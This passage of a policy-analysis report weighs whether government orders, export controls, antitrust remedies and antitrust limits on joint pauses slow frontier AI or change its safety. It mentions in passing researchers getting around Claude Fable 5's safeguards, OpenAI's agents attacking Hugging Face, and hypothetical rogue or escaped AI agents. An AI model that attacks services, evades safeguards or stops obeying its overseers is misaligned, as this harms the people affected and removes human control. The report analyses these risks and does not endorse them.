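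Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially halt all new releases of frontier models, because none can stop every jailbreak. The company supports a law that would let the government block unsafe releases based on clear rules and technical evidence. Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* likewise complains that the government has no set process for approving frontier models. Without one, a developer can't easily tell which safety measures would protect it from an order, so the threat of an order gives it only a weak reason to adopt any particular measure.

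### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

Three months earlier, Anthropic had come into conflict with the Pentagon over its terms, which prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that the company accept "all lawful uses", and it refused two days later. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Hegseth formally determined on 3 March that Claude posed a significant supply-chain risk, and the department then ordered its removal from military systems within 180 days.

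The Pentagon used two different laws to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, so Anthropic brought two court cases. In August a judge in California ruled against one designation, calling it "unlawful retaliation", as Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority said the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might change Claude so that it would not perform some national security tasks, according to Huamani (2026) in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. The Pentagon can therefore still keep Claude out of defence work. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*,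 thinks the court probably will.

The designation cost Anthropic customers but took away none of its chips or researchers. Traders on Manifold expected it to have little effect on development. In Manifold's *Outcomes of the Anthropic vs. US government feud?*, which appears to have had nearly 600 traders, prices from around March put these chances on events before July, except where the wording gave a later date:

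| Outcome | Price |
|---|---|
| The Pentagon signs a deal to use OpenAI's models instead | 94% |
| A court grants an injunction against the designation | 85% |
| An injunction survives for six months | 61% |
| Anthropic gives the government unrestricted access by choice | 6% |
| Amazon has to sell its stake in Anthropic or break with it in 2026 | 3% |
| Anthropic stops advancing AI capabilities | 2% |

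If the runner-up was three months behind, as in the earlier example, stopping Anthropic for good would have delayed the frontier by three months. A 2% chance of that is an expected delay of less than two days. Even this may be too high, because traders gain very little by correcting a price that is already near zero. But the last question covers only a complete stop, so the 2% leaves out the chance that Anthropic lost revenue and ended up with fewer chips. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 about three months after the designation, so it had not stopped.

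Government restrictions probably affect safety by changing what developers expect to happen to them. Traders gave an 85% chance that OpenAI would sign a contract with substantially weaker limits than Anthropic had demanded. A developer that sees a competitor lose business for refusing certain uses has a reason to refuse fewer uses itself. The ruling in Washington may add to this pressure, since a company that trains its model to decline some military tasks could seem to fit the court's description of a risk. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from a trade association of technology companies, warns that the decision leaves other contractors uncertain about what conduct is safe.

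The California ruling also supports the worry that officials might single out a company they dislike. But Anthropic was still fighting the designation in October, so losing defence contracts had not made it give in.

### Italy's suspension of ChatGPT in 2023

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on 1 April 2023, mainly because it saw no legal basis for OpenAI's mass collection of personal data to train its models. Italians regained access on 28 April, after OpenAI responded to the authority's concerns. The case is old by AI standards, but researchers have studied its effects in unusual detail.

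Kreitmeir and Raschky, economists at Monash University, used the suspension to measure how much software developers depended on ChatGPT. They looked at activity on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and compared the change in Italy with the change in nearby countries over the same days:

effect = (Italy after − Italy before) − (other countries after − other countries before).

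This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effects of anything that influenced all the countries equally, such as the approach of Easter. It works only if Italian developers would otherwise have followed the same trend as developers in the other countries.

In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) studied about 8,000 GitHub users and found that Italians who listed an employer or other organisation were about 50% less likely to release software during the first two working days after Italy's ChatGPT ban, but their output then recovered. Releases are rare, however, and total activity did not change significantly.

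Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced this paper a year later with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which reached a different conclusion. It compared more than 36,000 users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain over four working days before and after the suspension, and found no significant effect on overall output. But the chance that a user closed an issue (a reported bug or other task) on a given day fell by about 0.45 percentage points, from an average of 1.4%.

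Less experienced developers became about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two days, and project owners accepted more of their changes. ChatGPT often gave wrong answers about code in 2023, so beginners may have worked better without it. It may also have distracted them.

*Beyond Code* (2025), another study of the same suspension, estimates that developers' productivity immediately fell by 8.7%. The studies may disagree partly because they measure output differently. A forecaster who relied only on the 2023 draft would have believed there was a large disruption, which the same economists did not find when they looked at more data.

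Many Italians also got around the block. In the 2023 draft, a 100-point index of Google searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, rose by 52 points on the first working day. Use of Tor bridges, which hide that someone is using an anonymous network, rose by about 9% during the week. Because of such workarounds, the measured effect of a ban understates the harm to people who obeyed it. If, hypothetically, 30% of affected developers kept using ChatGPT through a VPN, a measured fall of 8.7% would mean a fall of about 12% among the rest (8.7 / 0.70 ≈ 12.4). Developers could also use AI tools that Italy had not blocked, such as GitHub Copilot, Claude and Google's Bard.

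The Italian suspension had almost no effect on AI timelines. OpenAI lost normal access to one national market for four weeks, but its researchers and chips were unaffected. The authority got OpenAI to respond within a month, much faster than an antitrust case could have, but the response was about privacy and had little to do with catastrophic risk.

### US chip controls on China

Chip controls restrict an input to AI development, so they are a better test of whether governments can slow it. The US has limited exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022 and has repeatedly changed which chips and customers the limits cover.

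In November 2026 Epoch AI compared the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, with one of China's largest, Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, counted the Huawei site's cooling units in satellite images to work out roughly how much power its AI buildings could use and how many chips they held. They estimated about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of an older type.

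Epoch AI compares chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would give the same computing power. An Ascend 910C counts as about 0.76 and one of Nvidia's newer B200s as about 2.5. The Horinger site comes to about 81,000 H100-equivalents (90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000), or 7% of Colossus 2's capacity. Even at the top of that range, it would have about an eighth. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028.

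One site can't represent a whole country, and the gap in total production is larger. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will produce roughly a twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. A shortage of memory is a large part of the reason. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips, to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. But by then Nvidia should get nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte. If Huawei smuggled in ten times its own supply that year, it would have about as much memory as Nvidia but would still produce a ninth of the computing power.

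#### Why the gap in models is smaller

Chinese models are much closer to American ones than these figures might suggest. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (April 2025) predicted that China would probably match US models that year despite having far fewer chips. The US still leads, but Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a report by The Information that researchers at the Chinese developer DeepSeek put the gap at three to six months in October 2026. This is close to the AI Futures Project's estimate of four to eight months.

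One reason is that when AI is improving fast, a developer with much less computing power is only a fairly short time behind. In the compute model described earlier, a developer with a tenth of the training computing power and equally good algorithms would have a time horizon 2.8 times shorter. At the current pace of growth in time horizons measured by METR, it would be about five months behind.

Chinese developers have also had access to much more computing power than China produces. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, puts the foreign computing power they rent remotely at about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The first figure is about 12 times the capacity of the Horinger site. It is also more than the total for all the Ascend 910C chips sold by March 2026, which comes to

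907,000 × 0.76 ≈ 690,000 H100-equivalents.

Other developers bought smuggled chips or trained their models on the outputs of American models, which is called distillation. Moonshot got most of its access to Nvidia chips through data centres outside China, and these chips were vital to training its Kimi K3 model in summer 2026.

#### How much is due to the controls

Cottier and Bye say that Huawei lags Nvidia because of US export controls. An estimate by analysts at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) also suggests that the controls hold back a great deal of computing power. If the US exported 3 million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026, they argue, China would gain more AI computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so these chips would equal the computing power of roughly 37 Horinger sites.

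China might have trailed even without the export controls. Epoch AI partly blames China's lag on the software for its chips, which it describes as bug-prone and poorly documented. It expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for at least the next few years. Nvidia had years to build its software before the controls began. Beijing has also been blocking imports of Nvidia chips and pressing companies to buy Chinese ones, so some of today's shortage is China's choice. Beijing might have chosen differently, though, if it trusted the US to keep selling.

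A Huawei executive argued in 2025 that Chinese chip companies had largely overcome the controls and that Chinese models rivalled American ones (reported in Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*). Huawei sells the alternative to Nvidia's chips, so it has an interest in making the first claim, and the estimates of its production are evidence against that claim. The claim about models is more plausible, but models trained on rented Nvidia chips do not show that Huawei's chips are good enough.

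The evidence that the controls reduced China's supply of computing power is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they delayed its models. Nobody has a good estimate of how large the gap between American and Chinese models would be without the controls.

A new rule could provide better evidence. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that since 19 November, data centres that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies have needed a licence to use advanced chips. The rule also requires licences to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, though many US-owned customers are exempt. Existing data centres have 90 days to get a licence, according to Parekh, and Moonshot has already abandoned a $150 million deal to use chips in Indonesia.

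Other things changed at almost the same time. OpenAI and Anthropic began policing distillation much more aggressively in September, and Nvidia announced on 17 November that it would stop selling to China. If Chinese models fall further behind in 2027, it will be hard to tell which change caused it. Comparing Moonshot with Chinese developers that rented few foreign chips could help. If Moonshot fell behind the others, the new rule would be a likely cause, but if they all fell behind equally, the crackdown on distillation would be a better explanation.

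Export controls on chips mainly affect the length of the US lead. A longer lead gives American companies more room to slow down, but it lowers risk only if they do. Delaying Chinese developers would not directly delay the frontier, because American companies set it. The controls might even bring very capable AI slightly closer, since Nvidia can sell the chips to American developers instead.

### Finished models and the inputs to new ones

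The Italian suspension and the June order removed finished products from the market almost at once, and users got them back within a month. Neither took away much that the developer needed for its next model. A chip shortage takes longer to matter, but its effects accumulate, because a developer that can't buy chips this year has fewer for every later experiment and training run. The resources a restriction takes away from researchers are therefore a better guide to whether it will affect timelines than the number of customers it inconveniences.

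However, finished models are also becoming inputs for training new ones. DeepSeek's researchers thought the US lead over China could grow by three to six months, to nine months, if American companies completely prevented distillation, which lets Chinese developers learn from models already on sale.

Developers also use their newest models to do research. If all of a company's researchers lost access to their best model for six months and worked half as fast without it, the company would lose three months of research labour. An order would have this effect only if it restricted internal use, as Amodei's proposed waiting period would. The June order restricted internal use only for foreign employees, so Anthropic's American researchers could still use models that its customers could not.

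## Whether more competition speeds AI up or makes it less safe

Most antitrust remedies give something to a company's competitors, such as a licence, data or access to customers. An effective remedy could therefore speed up the arrival of very capable AI, and it could also change how carefully companies test what they build. These two effects need separate estimates, because a remedy might speed up progress only slightly and still lead companies to cut their testing by half.

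### Opening up the Bell System

The best evidence on how competition affects the pace of progress comes from the Bell System, which dominated American telephone service until 1984. Its parent company, AT&T, owned local telephone companies, the manufacturer Western Electric, and Bell Labs, where researchers invented the transistor.

In 1949 the Justice Department sued to separate Western Electric from AT&T. The Defense Department lobbied to keep the companies together, and the case ended in January 1956 with a milder settlement. AT&T had to license 7,820 existing patents free of charge, about 1.3% of all US patents then in force, and stay out of every industry except telecommunications.

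*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) measured how much other inventors built on Bell's patents. A new patent must cite the earlier ones it builds on, even if they are free to use, so citations give a rough count of follow-on inventions. The paper compared 4,533 Bell patents with about 70,000 others from the same years and fields that had been cited equally often before 1949. The two groups were cited at similar rates until 1954, the year Bell offered to license its patents to settle the case. Bell's patents were then cited more often, and over five years the settlement raised follow-on invention by 17%. The rise was 32% among start-ups and individual inventors but only about 6% among large, old companies.

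None of the increase came from telecommunications, the industry the government had sued over. Bell's telephone companies would connect only telephones made by Western Electric, so a competitor with a free licence still had almost no customers. The journal version of the study, by Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020), also found a lasting increase only in other industries.

The government sued again in 1974, and in 1984 it separated the local telephone companies from the rest of Bell. The local companies could then buy equipment from anyone, and Western Electric's share of their purchases fell from 92% in 1982 to 58% in 1986. *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) compared technologies in which Bell had been active with similar ones in which it had not. Patents in Bell's technologies rose by 19% a year relative to the others (95%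 confidence interval of 7% to 31%). Bell's own patents fell by 24%, but its number of top inventions did not fall. Spending on research also rose, so companies were not just patenting more of what they already did. The paper found a similar increase, of about 15%, in oil technologies after the break-up of Standard Oil in 1911.

Compulsory licensing may not always speed up research. Watzinger and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Sampat and Williams, who found that patents on human genes had no effect on follow-on research. If a patent isn't holding back research, forcing its owner to license it won't speed that research up. Compulsory licensing can also make invention less profitable, because competitors replace the leader sooner. The Bell case is a poor test of this effect because Bell was a regulated monopoly and did not sell products in the industries that benefited. An AI company that expected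 a court to make it share its next breakthrough with competitors would have less reason to fund it.

### What Google must share

The remedies in the Google search case resemble the 1956 settlement more than the 1984 break-up, since Google keeps Chrome and Android. For six years, Google can't sign exclusive contracts for its search engine, Chrome, Google Assistant or the Gemini app, though it can still pay phone makers and browser companies to feature them. It must also give qualified competitors some of its web index and some data about what users search for and click on. While those competitors build their own search engines, Google must sell them search results on ordinary commercial terms.

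AI companies that compete with Google in search can qualify. Qualifying could help them, because chatbots search the web to answer questions about recent events. An OpenAI executive testified in 2025 that Google had turned down a request to supply search results for ChatGPT.

However, the remedies don't give anyone Google's chips or its methods for training AI. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) also notes that user data are not the main reason language models improve. The remedies may therefore improve competitors' products without helping their research much. They could still help research indirectly if better search brought in more customers, whose payments would buy more chips.

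### Why computing power is different from a patent

Korinek and Vipra explain why AI might end up with very few developers. Training a frontier model costs a great deal and running it costs comparatively little, so a company with many customers can spread the training cost over more of them. Spending on computing power for frontier models had roughly tripled every year. Unless revenue grows as fast, the market can support fewer and fewer developers. The company with the best AI can also use it to build the next model, which might let it keep widening its lead.

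So far, competition among AI developers has increased. In September 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of other models, but by November 2024, 16 AI developers had a model that surpassed the original GPT-4. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, reports that the number of developers offering the best available combinations of quality and price rose from two to eight in three years. A model usually remains one of the best combinations for only a few months.

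The markets that supply AI developers are more concentrated than the market for AI models. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) measures concentration in the AI supply chain by adding up the squares of companies' percentage market shares, so a market with only one company scores 10,000. The scores are about 1,150 for the use of AI models, 1,410 for cloud computing, 4,174 for memory chips and 10,000 for the machines that print circuits on advanced chips. An antitrust case against a model developer would therefore concern one of the most competitive parts of the industry.

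The Bell results carry over only partly. Any number of companies can use the same patent at once, but a chip can do only one company's work at a time. Suppose a court transferred half of a leading developer's computing power to a newcomer with equally good algorithms. In the compute model described earlier, each would have a time horizon

1 − 2^(−0.454) ≈ 27%

shorter than the leader would otherwise have had. There would be more competition, but the frontier would be about 1.6 months further back at the current pace.

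Algorithms are more like patents, because an owner who shares them loses only its advantage. AI developers mostly keep their best methods secret, so the nearest equivalent of the 1956 settlement would be an order to disclose them. A newcomer without chips could probably do little with OpenAI's methods, just as a telephone maker could do little with Bell's patents. Companies like Google and Meta would benefit most, because they already have the computing power.

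As a rough estimate, suppose such an order sped up the discovery of algorithms by 17%, the figure from the 1956 study. Algorithms account for about half of the growth in time horizons in the compute model, so horizons would grow about 8% faster, or about one extra month of progress a year. This is probably too high for the frontier, since much of the Bell increase came from small companies finding new uses for old inventions. A case as long as Google's would also delay the start of any speedup by years.

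Ending the partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers might even slow AI down. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on ‘Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition’* (2025), Jack Corrigan of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank, says the partnerships allowed a "relentless pursuit of scale". He thinks that without them the industry probably could not have scaled up its models so far, and would have had more reason to look for cheaper methods. He favours competition because he expects it to produce more breakthroughs, so on his account a break-up would encourage those even as it slowed scaling.

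### A race between two teams, and between five

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of the worry that competition makes AI less safe. In the model, *n* teams each want to build the first very powerful AI.

- Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ.
- Each team chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
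- The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down.
- The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures hostility.

μ is how much skill matters compared with skipping precautions. If μ is 1, skipping every precaution helps a team as much as moving from the lowest skill level to the highest, and if μ is 5, skipping them all helps a fifth as much as that move.

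The simplest case is one in which nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All the teams then choose the same *s*, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team reduces its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* − *s*(1 − *e*) = *se*, so the team gains *se*ε/μ. But it might have won anyway, and that victory is now more dangerous, which costs it ε/*n*. The teams stop cutting corners when the gain equals the cost:

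*s* = μ / (*en*),

or at complete safety if this is more than 1. With μ and *e* both equal to 1, the risk of disaster is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. Each of the five has less to lose from a dangerous victory because it is less likely to win in the first place.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these risks of disaster:

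| Importance of skill (μ) | Hostility (*e*) | What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Nothing | 50% | 80% |
| 1 | 1 | Its own capability | 67% | 83% |
| 1 | 1 | Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% |
| 1 | 0.5 | Nothing | 0% | 60% |
| 1 | 0.5 | Its own capability | 56% | 72% |
| 1 | 0.5 | Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | Nothing | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 0.5 | Its own capability | 3.0% | 1.3% |
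| 5 | 0.5 | Everyone's capability | 9.7% | 22% |

Greater hostility between teams never makes the race safer, and neither does a smaller role for skill. Ignorance is the safest condition in every group of rows. Adding teams usually raises the risk, but lowers it when skill matters a lot and teams know only their own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the better of two.

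Frontier AI companies publish test scores and can try one another's products, so their situation is closest to the case in which every team's capability is known. In that case, the leader chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up, up to a maximum of 1. If it took more precautions than that, the runner-up would find it worthwhile to take more risk and overtake it. Adding teams increases the danger because it makes a close runner-up more likely.

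A remedy could therefore raise the risk without adding any companies. If hostility is 1 and the leader is ahead by 0.4, the risk of disaster is 60%. If a court then orders the leader to share its methods, and this halves the lead to 0.2, the risk rises to 80%.

Nobody has measured μ or *e* for real companies, so these percentages are not forecasts. The model also assumes each team chooses its precautions once, and that no customer, court or government penalises it for choosing badly.

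### Later models that limit the result

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models companies that divide their computing power between research and customers. In the model, a catastrophe at any company ruins them all, but companies that arrive early have a better chance of winning a commercial prize.

| Racing companies | Share of computing power for capability research | Months to reach AI that surpasses top experts | Risk of catastrophe |
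|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
| Three | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Four or five | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |

The figures for three companies are assumptions. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from the AI Futures Project's worked example and set the pull of the prize so that three companies would choose 50%. The model adds the comparison with other numbers of companies. Most of the increase comes from adding the third company, so a remedy that added a sixth company would matter much less than one that added a third.

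In Gan's model, sharing can also reduce risk. If every company published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, so none would gain from hurrying. They would slow to the pace they would have chosen jointly, which takes 69 months and carries a 6% risk. But if a court made one company hand over its methods once, companies would still gain from being first to the next advance. Gan adds that real releases come late, that companies would keep some research private, and that foreign competitors could use whatever was published.

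In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that above a critical number of companies, companies race even though they expect success to leave them worse off. Giving each company more resources always makes very capable AI arrive sooner, but whether this raises or lowers the risk once it arrives depends on whether the number of companies is above or below that threshold. They also conclude that dividing a fixed total of resources among more companies shifts effort from safety to speed.

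Two other models describe competitors who hold back. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two companies that are level both pause if their AI is only slightly too capable for safety measures to handle, and race if it is far too capable. According to Gan's summary, hidden capabilities make such restraint harder to sustain, whereas ignorance made the teams in the 2013 model safer. The results differ because companies in the newer model can react to each other over time, so each needs to see whether the other has really paused.

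*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that a company may also delay a release to learn from its competitors' mistakes. Companies are more likely to rush their releases when their technologies are similar.

In most of the models, more companies mean more danger if being first is valuable and a disaster would hurt everyone. None has been tested against the behaviour of real AI companies.

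### The case against having only a few companies

Having fewer developers would also be dangerous, for reasons that most models of AI races leave out. Korinek and Vipra warn that if AI could do any cognitive work, whoever controlled the leading systems could gain unprecedented economic and political power. Some people would still be in control, but if their AI stopped obeying them, few others would have systems capable of resisting it.

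Outsiders would also find it harder to check a dominant company. The researchers who got around Claude Fable 5's safeguards in June 2026 worked at Amazon, which has its own AI experts. The government could take Fable 5 off the market because customers had other models to use. It might not have done so if most hospitals and banks had depended on Fable 5. Corrigan similarly argues that companies find new rules harder to resist when a competitor is willing to comply.

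Employees also need somewhere else to work. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they disagreed with its increasingly commercial direction, but their departure also added another competitor to the race.

Corrigan also worries about resilience. In 2024 a faulty update from one security company, CrowdStrike, disrupted airports and many other businesses. If most of the economy ran on one AI model, a hidden flaw in it could disrupt many industries at once.

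Whether extra companies help here depends on what a catastrophe requires. Suppose each developer's AI has an independent 5% chance of turning against its users. If a single rogue system is enough, the risk is 5% with one developer and

1 − 0.95^5 ≈ 23%

with five. If the other systems can contain a rogue one, so that at least three of the five must fail, the risk is only about 0.1%. The same five companies are either much more dangerous than one or much safer. But the second result depends heavily on independence. Developers use similar methods and data, and if all five systems shared the same flaw, the risk would be 5% again.

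Competition might also reward safety directly. The Civitas Institute, a think tank in Texas, argues that a competitive market can produce well-behaved AI if customers know the risks of each product. This is plausible for a coding agent that deletes its user's files, but less so for a catastrophe, whose victims would mostly be people who never bought the product. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that companies have less reason to prevent harm to others, and that those that invest heavily in precautions may lose ground to faster competitors.

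### Which way each remedy pushes

| Remedy | Effect on pace | Effect on safety |
|---|---|---|
| Make Google sell its stake in Anthropic | Small, unless Anthropic loses future funding | Slightly worse if it increases hostility; better if it keeps power dispersed |
| Share search data | Very small | Very small |
| Share training methods once | Faster for companies that already have chips | Worse if it narrows the lead |
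| Share all capability findings continuously | Slower in Gan's model | Better in Gan's model, if nobody can cheat |
| Separate cloud companies from AI developers | Uncertain | More companies at the frontier, but less power for the cloud companies |

The two accounts conflict, for example, over a forced sale of Google's stake in Anthropic. While Google owns the stake, it gains something if Anthropic wins. In the 2013 model this lowers hostility, so a forced sale would make Google slightly more willing to take risks. Someone worried about concentrated power would welcome the sale because it would make the two companies more independent.

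The effect of separating cloud businesses from model development is harder to judge. Corrigan says Amazon, Google and Microsoft have two thirds of the world's cloud market and can train their own models at cost while charging other developers a premium. Separation would put developers on more equal terms, but it would also remove investors who have paid for much of the computing power. The 1984 break-up of AT&T worked because it opened a network that competitors needed. AI developers can already choose among several clouds, so the gain would probably be smaller.

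### What would tell the accounts apart

Researchers could test whether close competition makes AI companies careless by checking company records for the time between the end of training and release, the share of computing power that goes to safety work, and the number of planned tests skipped. If the racing models are right, these measures should worsen when a competitor catches up and improve when it falls behind. If a company with a long lead tests no more than before, tells outsiders less and lobbies harder against regulation, market concentration is the greater worry.

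Simply comparing how much companies test under more and less competition could mislead, because a dangerous new capability may change both the competition and the testing. Better evidence would come from cases where an outside event suddenly sets back one company, such as the June 2026 order that took Anthropic's best models off the market for 18 days. Investigators could check whether its competitors used that time to test more or to win customers. OpenAI limited its next release that month, but at the government's request, so this is weak evidence of how it responds to competition.

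In November 2026, Anthropic decided to delay pretraining for more than a month, even though OpenAI was about level with it. This is some evidence against the most pessimistic view of the race, in which no company slows down for safety while a rival is close. But Anthropic delayed to improve its protection against theft, which also protects its commercial position. A month's delay to investigate whether its AI would obey people would be stronger evidence.

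The risk also depends on how many independent chances there are to stop a disaster. Researchers could test whether a technique that makes one company's agents misbehave usually works on other companies' agents. If it does, having more developers adds ways for things to go wrong but offers little protection. The case for having several developers is much stronger if their agents mostly fail in different ways and one company's systems often detect and stop another's escaped agents.

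## Whether antitrust law stops companies from slowing down together

Antitrust law could bring very capable AI closer even if no agency issues an order. Suppose the leading developers all wanted to slow down, but their lawyers warned them that agreeing to do so might be illegal. Each company would probably continue at full speed, because slowing down alone would mostly give a competitor the lead. How much this matters depends on how strictly courts would treat such an agreement, and on whether the companies would make one even if it were clearly legal.

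### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But they treat a few kinds of agreement between competitors as illegal per se and refuse to hear any justification. Price-fixing is one of these. Limiting output is another, because when competitors all agree to make less of something, their customers can't turn to another supplier.

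A court could easily see a coordinated pause as a limit on output, since competitors would be agreeing not to develop or release certain products for a while. If the court held the pause illegal per se, it would not consider evidence that the pause had prevented a catastrophe. But limits on output aren't always illegal per se. In NCAA v. Board of Regents (1984), the Supreme Court wrote that they ordinarily are, but it applied the rule of reason to a limit on televised college football because teams have to agree on some rules to have a sport at all. The Court still struck the limit down.

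Safety may not count as a justification even under the rule of reason. An association of engineers banned its members from bidding against one another on price, arguing that such competition would endanger the public. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead (2026) infers in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that courts are unlikely to accept that competition itself is too dangerous for a particular industry.

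Nicholas Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, sees how a court might treat AI differently, because the possible harm is catastrophic and most of the victims would never have dealt with the companies. A pause that began only when a model failed a safety test would also be much narrower than the engineers' ban, which covered dangerous and harmless projects alike.

### How the design of a pause changes the legal risk

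Felstead compares several versions of a scheme that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed. Under this scheme, developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it and notifies the others, who stop work on similar models. They all resume once they have dealt with the danger and met agreed safety thresholds.

| Design | Antitrust risk | Would the pause hold? |
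|---|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement | Probably not, because no company can count on the others |
| Each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers pauses | Medium, because one company's failed test still stops another company's work | More likely, if the auditor can see enough |
| The companies sign a formal agreement with one another | High, because a court might find it illegal per se | Most likely, because the agreement can include inspections and penalties |

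Promises, notifications, inspections and penalties for cheating make a pause credible, but a plaintiff could use each of them to prove that the companies had an agreement. A law that required developers to stop at certain thresholds would avoid this problem, since complying with a law doesn't count as conspiring.

A company that loses a private antitrust suit owes three times the harm it caused. Suppose 20 million subscribers each pay $240 a year for chatbots, and a court finds that a year's slowdown made the service worth 5% less to them. With these invented figures, the damages are

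3 × 20 million × $240 × 0.05 = $720 million.

If the companies had a 10% chance of losing, the expected cost would be $72 million, which would hardly deter an industry spending hundreds of billions of dollars on infrastructure. But business customers could claim far more, and Felstead thinks a company's lawyers would also worry about years of litigation and about state attorneys general, who don't have to follow federal enforcement policy.

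### The dispute in 2026

In June the Anthropic Institute, which is part of Anthropic, wrote that the company expected to slow down or pause if other frontier developers verifiably did the same. That summer more than 1,000 employees of frontier companies signed the open letter asking the government to help pace AI development.

On 23 July two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* explains that the bill would protect companies that share information about certain serious risks, or that jointly delay developing or releasing AI because of them. The risks include losing the ability to oversee AI or switch it off. Companies would have to notify the Justice Department before a joint delay and, if sued, prove that they had acted in good faith and only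 to address those risks.

Dario Amodei made the idea much more prominent on 12 September with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mostly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He thought an extra year or two to work on safety could greatly reduce the risk.

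Amodei proposed that every frontier company first give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would finally seek an agreement with authoritarian countries. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access. Amodei called some of the coordination between companies "legally challenging" and wanted the government to issue a narrow waiver for certain conversations about safety.

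*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, SpaceX's AI company and Google DeepMind responded favourably in public the same day. OpenAI's Sam Altman added that his company did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption to start giving the public confidence in its safety.

Officials in Washington were much less receptive. Trump rejected the calls for regulation within days and described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy". On 15 September, FTC chair Ferguson said that "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Republican senator Josh Hawley told a hearing that "there is no world" in which he would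 agree to an exemption.

Other senators had tried to add an antitrust exemption for AI to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). According to Law360, AI companies also asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow down together. Their request went well beyond the waiver for conversations that Amodei had described, and the Trump administration dismissed it as "moat-digging".

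#### The class action

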